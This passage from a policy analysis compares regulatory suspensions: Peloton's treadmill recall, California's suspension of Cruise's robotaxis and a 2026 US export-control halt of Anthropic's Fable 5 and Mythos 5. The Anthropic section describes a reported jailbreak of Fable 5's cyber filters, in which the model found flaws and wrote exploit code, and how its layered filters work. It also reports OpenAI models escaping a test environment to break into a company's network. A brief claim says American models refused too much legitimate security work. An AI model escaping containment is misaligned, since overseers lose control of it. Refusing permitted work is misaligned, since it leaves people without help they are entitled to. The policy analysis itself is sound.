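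On 5 May, 18 days after the warning, Peloton agreed to recall about 125,000 machines and offer full refunds. The number of known incidents had risen to 72, including 29 injuries to children, probably in part because the publicity prompted other owners to report incidents. The chief executive, John Foley, apologised and said the company should have cooperated with the CPSC from the start. Peloton also introduced software that locked the treadmill after each use, and in 2023 the CPSC approved a guard for the back of the machine.

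In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of just over $19 million. About $16 million was for failing to report the hazard immediately, the legal maximum at the time for a related series of violations. The rest was for distributing 38 treadmills after the recall. The penalty came just over four years after the first reports and was small for a company with billions of dollars in annual sales.

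### False alarms and late warnings

Supporters of section 6(b) argue that a government warning can ruin a small firm before anyone checks the facts, and that a retraction does not bring customers back. In 1973 the CPSC mistakenly put toys made by Marlin, a small Wisconsin company, on a list of banned products, although the firm had already corrected the fault behind an earlier ban. Marlin lost most of its Christmas trade and laid off most of its workers. A phone call to the company would have exposed the error. But section 6(b) was already law, so it protects firms only if officials follow it. Supporters also argue that firms report problems more readily if they know the CPSC will not immediately publish their reports.

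Critics reply that section 6(b) gives companies leverage over the CPSC. They say the agency may accept a weaker warning or a later date to avoid a dispute, while consumers continue using the product. Their best example is the Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies made by Fisher-Price. On 5 April 2019 the CPSC and Fisher-Price issued a warning that mentioned ten deaths. Three days later *Consumer Reports* linked the product to at least 32 deaths. It had the details because the CPSC had accidentally sent it data without removing product names, a disclosure that section 6(b) is meant to prevent. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million sleepers four days after the article.

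In 2021, after the Peloton dispute, members of Congress introduced the Sunshine in Product Safety Act, which would have repealed section 6(b). Peloton is weaker evidence for repeal than the Rock 'n Play. Peloton had reports for more than two years without passing them on, much longer than the 15-day notice period, and repeal would not have given the CPSC those reports. Higher penalties for late reporting might have helped more. The stricter protection for firms' own reports is harder to defend in a case like this, because the maker often knows of incidents that nobody else does.

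A firm needs some time to catch a factual error, but it rarely needs 15 days to tell officials that they have named the wrong product. When a hazard can kill, a day or two of notice would prevent most mistakes like the one that hurt Marlin. The CPSC can already shorten the notice period, but only after making a formal finding, and a cautious agency may prefer to negotiate.

Congress instead made publication the default for the CPSC's public database of consumer complaints, SaferProducts.gov, which opened in 2011. The agency sends each eligible report to the manufacturer, where practicable within five working days, and generally publishes it ten working days later. To stop publication, the manufacturer normally has to show that the report is materially inaccurate. It can also have its own comments published alongside the report. In 2012, a federal judge stopped the CPSC from publishing a report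 that linked a company's product to a baby's death, because he found the report misleading. He also let the company sue under a false name and sealed much of the case. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the public was entitled to know the company's name and read the court records.

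## Staged permits for driverless cars and the suspension of Cruise

Driverless cars in California, like medicines, need approval in stages before they reach the public. A firm needs one permit to test a self-driving car on public roads, another to test it without a human driver, and a third to open it to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues all three and can suspend them. In October 2023 it suspended two permits held by Cruise, a robotaxi company about 79% owned by General Motors (GM). A Cruise car had dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and the company had not told the DMV about it.

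### What each permit requires

California's first testing rules date from 2014. A firm needed $5 million in insurance and could then register 10 vehicles and 20 drivers for a year for $150, according to Autoblog (2014). The DMV has since added stages and asked for more evidence. The current sequence appears in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

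| Permit | Who is in the car | What the firm must show |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A driver who can take over at once | Insurance and a safety case |
| Driverless testing | Nobody has to be in the driver's seat | 50,000 miles of testing with a driver, and a safety case |
| Deployment | Members of the public | 50,000 miles of driverless testing, a safety case, and a year's data on crashes, hard braking and stranded cars |

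These mileages are for cars designed to run without a driver. Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each stage.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system does not pose an unreasonable risk. The definition in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the risk of "exacerbating injury" as well as causing it, which fits what happened in the Cruise crash. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that firms only have to describe their evidence because the full set may be too technical and bulky to submit. The DMV can ask for more and consult outside experts, but it starts from the firm's own account.

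A car maker needs new permission from the California DMV to move from one stage to the next, unlike a drug sponsor moving between trial phases. If the DMV is slow to decide, the maker must wait. The stages continue after deployment. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a firm that wants to enter a new area, use a new type of road or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour must normally test for another 25,000 miles and get the change approved.

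Firms used to report every "disengagement", meaning each time the car left self-driving mode during a test. The DMV dropped this requirement because the count included routine and precautionary takeovers and gave little insight into safety. Firms now report failures that stop the system from driving reliably. The revised draft made these reports monthly for driverless testing and quarterly for deployment, according to Transport Topics' *California Advances New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*.

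None of these permits alone allows a firm to run a paid robotaxi service. The firm also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the 2026 rules left the commission's requirements unchanged.

The two agencies can make conflicting decisions. San Francisco had asked the commission to let robotaxis expand only in increments, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). In August 2023 the commission instead let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for rides throughout the city at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

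### The crash and the briefings

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and its human driver fled. The impact threw the pedestrian into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at almost 19 miles an hour, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

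Cruise (2024) published two outside investigations of the episode. The engineering firm Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting her either, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking. The car's software wrongly registered a side impact, so it tried to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept the software from recognizing this. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, the software would have let it travel as far as 100 feet, according to notes on the investigation by Luu, a software engineer.

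The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told the authorities. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved after the collision, and more than 100 employees knew of the dragging before the day's briefings began. At 11:30 a.m., Cruise met the DMV and the California Highway Patrol. An engineer played, or tried to play, a 45-second video of the dragging over a poor internet connection. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise had planned to let the video "speak for itself" and answer questions, but no one at the DMV knew to ask about the dragging.

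That afternoon the same video played properly for the city's police, fire and transport officials. They saw the car move again, had the video replayed several times and asked about it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and requested the footage on 10 October. Cruise first showed the DMV a different video, which lacked the camera angles that showed the movement most clearly, and uploaded the full one on 13 October. The clip Cruise had shown reporters ended just before its own car hit the pedestrian.

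### The suspension

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, so the order resembled a partial hold on a drug trial. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives four legal grounds, which amount to complaints that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld or misrepresented safety information.

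Cruise had some chance to respond before the suspension. At a meeting on 16 October, DMV and Highway Patrol officials accused it of misleading them, and its staff replied that they had shown the full video. But Cruise heard only on 23 October that a suspension was likely, from a political consultant with a contact in the governor's office. The next morning its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, called the DMV's director to plead for another solution. Cruise received the order by email at 10:28 a.m., just as the DMV announced it publicly.

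The driverless testing order, California DMV (2023), gave Cruise 60 days to request a hearing before the director or the director's representative. A request would not lift the suspension, which had no end date. To get its permits back, Cruise had to explain the cause of the crash, show that it had tested a remedy, and say why it had not shared complete data at first.

The order set no deadline for holding a hearing if Cruise requested one. The racehorse trainer Barchi won his case partly because the law set no date for his hearing, so Cruise might have had a similar complaint. But a court could well have allowed the DMV more time, because the danger was physical and the video was better evidence than a disputed urine test.

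### Unsafe cars or withheld information

The evidence that the cars were unsafe is stronger. The DMV had the video, and Cruise explained on 16 October that the car had tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. Exponent later confirmed the fault, and Cruise recalled 950 driving systems to correct it. Luu records that on the day after the crash, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet, but Vogt and the chief operating officer refused.

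Cruise could reply that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but the injury was severe, and the earlier record offered limited reassurance until somebody knew how often the software misread a collision. The DMV also let the cars run for 11 days after it received the full video, which weakens a claim of immediate danger, although it needed some of that time to find out why the car had moved.

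The complaint about information is partly proven. Cruise concedes that nobody mentioned the dragging to the DMV on 3 October, which establishes an omission. The DMV also said that the video it saw ended before the car moved again. Cruise's staff denied this, and a forensic review could not determine which video they had played.

Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone intended to mislead regulators. This finding deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM, and interviewed 88 of Cruise's current and former employees and contractors but no regulators. It also reported evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV missed the dragging. However, Cruise sent the full video to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, within hours of briefing the agency on 3 October. This makes it unlikely that the company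 was trying to hide the dragging.

The omission helps explain why the DMV issued such a broad order. A regulator that trusts a firm can respond to a software fault with a narrow remedy, such as letting the firm keep some cars running while it tests the repair. But if the regulator no longer believes what the firm says about its crashes, it cannot easily tell whether a narrow remedy is enough.

### The penalties and the end of the business

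| Authority | Complaint | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Public Utilities Commission | Incomplete information and misleading public comments | $112,500 (June 2024) |
| NHTSA | Crash reports that left out the dragging | $1.5 million (September 2024) |
| US Justice Department | A false report to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 (November 2024) |

In the commission's case, Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million fine and offered $75,000, according to Fortune's *GM facing Justice Department investigation* (2024). The Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution, and Cruise admitted submitting the false report. Quinn Emanuel had attributed the gaps in the NHTSA reports to a paralegal whom the legal department barely supervised. Cruise's later admission makes that explanation harder to accept, although the admission concerned what Cruise told NHTSA, not the DMV.

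The fines came to about $2.1 million, trivial beside the more than $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise. The suspension did the company far more harm. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless service in every city, and in December 2023 it cut 24% of its workforce. It never regained its driverless permits in California. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. The suspension probably hastened that decision, but GM might have given up anyway.

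### Restrictions short of suspension

In April 2025, California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) proposed milder measures for incidents that "do not require a full suspension of the permit". The DMV adopted them a year later, after two rounds of revisions. It can now reduce a fleet's size, shrink its operating area, limit its hours or speed, keep it off certain roads or out of bad weather, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the firm submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

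The earlier worked example shows why such an order can come sooner. There, a full halt caused 5 units of harm a day and a real defect caused 50, so a halt was worthwhile once the probability of a defect passed 10%. Suppose the suspected fault matters mostly at night in the city centre. Keeping the cars out of the centre at night causes 1 unit of harm a day and, if the defect is real, prevents 40 of the 50, so it is worthwhile once the probability passes 1/40, or 2.5%. A full halt would then cause another 4 units a day and prevent the remaining 10, so it is worthwhile only above 40%. The regulator can therefore act on much weaker evidence, and has less need to halt the cars entirely while it investigates.

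The gain comes from restricting the specific source of danger. Halving the whole fleet gives up 2.5 units and prevents a loss of 25, so the threshold is still 10%. The DMV's August 2023 request to Cruise had this weakness, because it reduced the number of cars on the road without changing how each one would respond to a collision. After the October crash, limits on area or hours would not have helped much either, because the software could misread a collision anywhere. A safety driver could have stopped the car, and the suspension still allowed Cruise to test with one.

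Officials may also hesitate to use a severe power. In late 2025 an administrative judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California because the company had misled customers about its Autopilot driver-assistance software. *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* (Mui and Nieves, 2025) reports that the DMV did not impose the month-long suspension and gave Tesla time to correct the claims. The case concerned advertising rather than a crash, but it shows how unattractive a full halt can be when the firm is large. A fleet that is restricted rather than grounded also keeps producing data on whether the repair works.

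The new rules do not take full advantage of this. Unless a special ground applies, such as an open recall or a misrepresentation about safety, the DMV can restrict a deployed fleet at once only if it finds an "imminent hazard". This means a substantial likelihood that somebody will suffer a severe injury, or that a severe injury will get worse, before an investigation can finish. The test is close to the one Judge Corcoran used for phenformin. It is the same for a limit on night driving as for a total suspension, and if the evidence falls short, either order requires 30 days' notice. A lower threshold for mild restrictions would let the DMV act on early warnings without relying on requests.

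Firms now have a stronger right to a hearing. When the DMV gives 30 days' notice of an order, a firm has ten days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold before the order takes effect. If the DMV has not ruled by then, it must postpone the order until it does. When an order takes effect immediately, the firm has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is still the director or someone from the director's department.

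The DMV has also strengthened its access to crash data. Firms must give it the full crash reports that they file with NHTSA, and it can demand video and suspend a firm that fails to respond. But it requires each car to store sensor data only for the 30 seconds before a collision, which would not cover the Cruise car dragging the pedestrian afterwards.

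## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government used export controls, which are rules on what American firms may send abroad, to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order took effect immediately and lasted 18 days. California had been able to suspend Cruise because the company needed state permits to operate, but Anthropic needed no permission to release an AI model.

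### Four days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and gave it only to a few vetted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had filters meant to block access to those abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company's own staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and outside testers attacked the filters for thousands of hours before release, and that none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that opens a wide range of blocked tasks.

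On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without giving further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign staff in the United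 States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. That is possible, but officials had themselves demanded a total shutdown at 1 p.m. Their demand supports Peter Swire's view, reported in Scientific American, that the government used export law but wanted to block everyone, including Americans.

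### A grave flaw or a narrow one

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he was describing what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak that gave users of the consumer model access to Mythos's cyber abilities. By his account, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or pull the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the flaw. He thought a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor.

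The government had a reasonable answer to the complaint that other models have jailbreaks too. An official told Axios that those models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. A flaw in Fable 5's filters could matter more than the same flaw in a weaker model's because it could expose more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic itself had argued, when it first unveiled Mythos, that the model was too dangerous to release broadly (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

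Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not reached those abilities. Its argument depends on how the filters work, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes. Smaller AI systems check requests and answers, and block anything that looks like a dangerous security task. Because these filters make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer one of these requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets it to do one specific dangerous task, and a universal jailbreak allows a whole class of them. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

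In the Amazon report, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models for comparison and found that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested on the exploit, at least eight including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

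Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Commerce does not appear to have published any test that contradicts it. Some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that Fable 5 could not find all the security bugs in the Linux operating system and that Amazon was not claiming it could (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

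Still, the tests compared other models with what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's examples, so they could not show how much more a determined attacker might have got from it by the same route. That was the question worth investigating on 12 June, because the case for a halt depended on the answer, as the earlier worked example shows. If weaker models could already do as much, leaving Fable 5 online added almost no harm, and no level of suspicion justified a halt. If the technique led to the full abilities of Mythos, even a slight suspicion was enough to justify one. The public evidence supports Anthropic's account of what Amazon had found, but it does not show that a pause of a few days to investigate further would have been unreasonable.

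In its statements, Anthropic does not deny that it kept Fable 5 online after officials asked it to stop. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Anthropic later produced a fix, so the request was not absurd. But no company can train and test a new filter in 90 minutes, so by Friday afternoon Anthropic could comply only by taking the model offline.

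The Amazon finding also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had most of what Fable 5's filters were supposed to withhold and did not need a jailbreak. Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would better explain the order's scope. An Anthropic spokesperson said officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware. If it did drive the decision, Anthropic's response about the jailbreak did not address the government's actual concern.

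Some observers suspected that a grudge motivated the June order. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which Anthropic is fighting in court. The Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. Sacks denied any connection, and two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI, before launch, to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners, which makes it less likely that a grudge was the only motive. Anthropic, however, had received an order rather than a request, and only after its models had launched.

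### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", those partners' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 remained unavailable.

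Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first because Commerce could name the people who would use it. A list of those users on 12 June would have kept the model available to organisations defending critical infrastructure.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. He cited the company's commitments to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that the detailed terms are secret and that Lutnick set no criteria for deciding whether the company has broken them.

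In its own, longer list of promises, Anthropic says it will give government testers early access both to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security and to those models' safeguards. It also promises to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. When the filter blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it. The filter also catches more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms, and they could easily outnumber the real catches. Suppose users send 10 million coding requests a day, 100 of which use the reported technique. A filter that stops 99 of those and wrongly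 blocks an extra 1% of the rest will block about 100,000 harmless requests, or roughly 1,000 for each bypass it stops. If the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from Haiku 4.5, stopping it does not justify that many false alarms.

Overcautious filters can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. According to a letter from five senators (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), that company had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused too much of the work.

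The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, examined both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", but CAISI's opinion is public only in Anthropic's paraphrase. If this account is accurate, it is awkward for Commerce because it covers the safeguards in place when Lutnick acted, although strong safeguards can still contain a weakness.

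### A scale for jailbreaks

Neither side could appeal to an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. As first proposed, it scores four things:

1. capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available;
2. breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique opens;
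3. ease of weaponization, or how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack;
4. discoverability, or how easily somebody else could obtain the technique.

Anthropic says it will start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

The scale rightly starts with capability gain, which is what Anthropic and the government disagreed about. However, the proposal did not say how to combine the scores, and the choice of method can change the result. A technique that is simple to use and easy to find, but gives an attacker nothing new, might score 0, 2, 9 and 9 out of 10. Averaging the scores gives 5, which suggests a moderately serious problem, while multiplying them gives 0, which is closer to the truth.

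Deciding who does the scoring is also a problem. Amazon thought its own finding urgent enough to call the government at night, while Anthropic thought it minor, and both companies are helping to draft the scale. A regulator would need its own testers, or another independent judge, before it could rely on a score.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter. Export regulations normally apply to everyone and go through public rule-making, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, can also inform a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect. An order against every foreign national in the world was new. Officials had regularly used these confidential letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before issuing a broader public rule,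 according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce establish interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence use in certain countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's published text lists Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, among others. Chinese or Russian spying is a plausible concern with a model this good at hacking, but it does not obviously justify cutting off a British hospital or a Canadian law firm.

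The harder question is what Anthropic was exporting. Export law has long covered intangible technology as well as goods, and it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers three candidates: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

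A control best fits the weights, or numerical parameters, since anyone who has them has the technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer types a question, so controlling them would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

The models' answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items. Instructions for building a cyberweapon could qualify, for example. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers, and never identified the controlled items that the answers would help to make.

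The remaining possible basis is access, but Commerce's own past advice counts against it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June. It also said in a 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. The House passed a bill in January to bring remote access within export law, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

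Commerce could reply that access to a model can amount to acquiring it. In a process called distillation, a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. Engineers can do this, though it is laborious, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter more for an AI model.

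The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless finds the government's case persuasive on practical grounds. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) describes a fast, sweeping halt as the conservative move, which stops the possible export first and leaves the technical merits for later. That is a good argument for having an interim power, but it does not show that Congress gave Commerce this one, and the case against the order looks stronger on remote access. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly route within export law. Once BIS knows which abilities concern it, it could publish them in a temporary control category so that every developer knows the threshold.

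### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, it argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and that the models and their answers were "informational materials", which a related sanctions law protects from government control.

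Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and no ruling appears to have followed. Courts usually dismiss a case when they have nothing left to stop. Legion could argue that Lutnick expressly kept the right to reimpose the controls, and American courts are wary of letting the government end a lawsuit by pausing conduct that it may resume. Unless a judge accepts that argument, the government's theory that access is an export will remain untested, and the government could use it again.

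By then, nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter, organised by Stamos, asking the government to reverse the order. They argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to SC Media. Defense One (2026) reported that they wanted proper rule-making, and enforcement that gave firms "appropriate time" to repair a fault. Many of them defend networks professionally and had just lost a useful tool, so they too had an interest in the outcome, but they were also better placed than most to judge how serious the jailbreak was.

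On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, which Representative Liccardo's office published in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what tests supported the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that section 4817 requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

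Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review because "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from other departments that licence applications do. That may be right for section 744.22, but it does not settle what section 4817 required. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and said it came from "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not produce the assessment. If CAISI made one before 12 June, a version without the technical details would be the most useful document the government could release.

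Kessler also told members that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow Executive Order 14409, the June order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing AI models before release. The scheme is less voluntary if refusing to take part can lead to an export order.

In August the five senators asked the administration for its standards, its legal authority, and a process that would let firms see and rebut the case against them. They asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a repairable vulnerability or an unacceptable capability. They also worried that customers may choose Chinese models if Washington can switch off American ones without warning.

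### The order compared with older powers

Anthropic objected more to the procedure than to the government having the power to block deployments. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It later developed this position in a draft bill. Amodei had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived.

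The two sides give conflicting accounts of the notice Anthropic received. FDA staff normally telephone a drug sponsor before they halt a trial, so Friday's calls were not unusual. If officials refused to describe the threat, however, the calls did little to help the company fix it. Sacks says they asked Amodei to fix a particular bypass, which implies that they said more. Either way, less than a day passed between Amazon's call and an order covering a product with, by Anthropic's count, hundreds of millions of users. By comparison, Cruise had eight days between its tense meeting with the DMV and its suspension.

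The explanation for the order was less adequate than the notice. The FDA has to explain a clinical hold in writing, but Lutnick cited only legal provisions and gave no facts. Anthropic had to guess at the case against it. The company said that night that it had received only verbal evidence and had reviewed a report it "believed" to be the basis of the order.

The evidence may have been good enough for a short halt, since Amazon's report contained working examples and the Supreme Court had accepted weaker evidence against the racehorse trainer Barchi. But Amazon had invested in Anthropic and also sells its own AI services, so it had conflicting interests. The government should therefore have checked Amazon's finding against other models before acting, or within a day or two afterwards. Anthropic said on the first night that it had already made that comparison with GPT-5.5.

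The order had no expiry date, and the government had no deadline for hearing Anthropic's case. Anthropic's formal remedy was to apply for a licence from the department that had just imposed the requirement, under criteria that members of Congress were still asking about a week later. In practice, it negotiated privately while its newest product was offline. The Court had objected to a similar lack of a hearing deadline in Barchi's case, but judges defer more to the government on national security. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, so a firm must argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A fixed suspension of, say, five days, renewable only on written findings, would have given the government time to repeat Amazon's tests.

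Commerce could also have issued a milder order. Fable 5 could already pass blocked requests to a weaker model, and Commerce could have asked Anthropic to do that with every security-related request while the department investigated, much as the DMV can now keep a robotaxi fleet out of certain streets. Some users might also have bypassed that filter, but everyone else could have kept using the model for work unrelated to hacking. British law would also have let the firm claim compensation if the suspicion proved unfounded. American export law has no such scheme, and the customers who lost 18 days of service had to rely on their contracts.

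The government published neither the order nor its reasons. The public learned of the shutdown from Anthropic, of the government's case from a post by Sacks and from anonymous officials, and of the letter's contents when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Commerce could have published the letter on the first evening without helping hackers, because it did not contain a working jailbreak, which would have been sensible to keep secret.

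## Testing AI models before release in the United States and China

The June order stopped two models that Anthropic had already released. Pre-release testing can reveal a danger before customers depend on a model. In the United States such testing is voluntary, at least in law. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public.

### Testing by agreement

The American tests began with two agreements in August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI promised the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body now called CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

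On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testing this version shows what an attacker could gain by defeating the safeguards, whereas a refusal from the normal version shows only that they worked that time. If the model cannot do a dangerous task even without its safeguards, a jailbreak hardly matters, a point that Anthropic and the government could not settle in June.

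CAISI has said that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched, according to Carvao's *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026). But the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, and they did not cover other frontier developers. The number of evaluations does not show how often CAISI found serious problems.

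### Executive Order 14409

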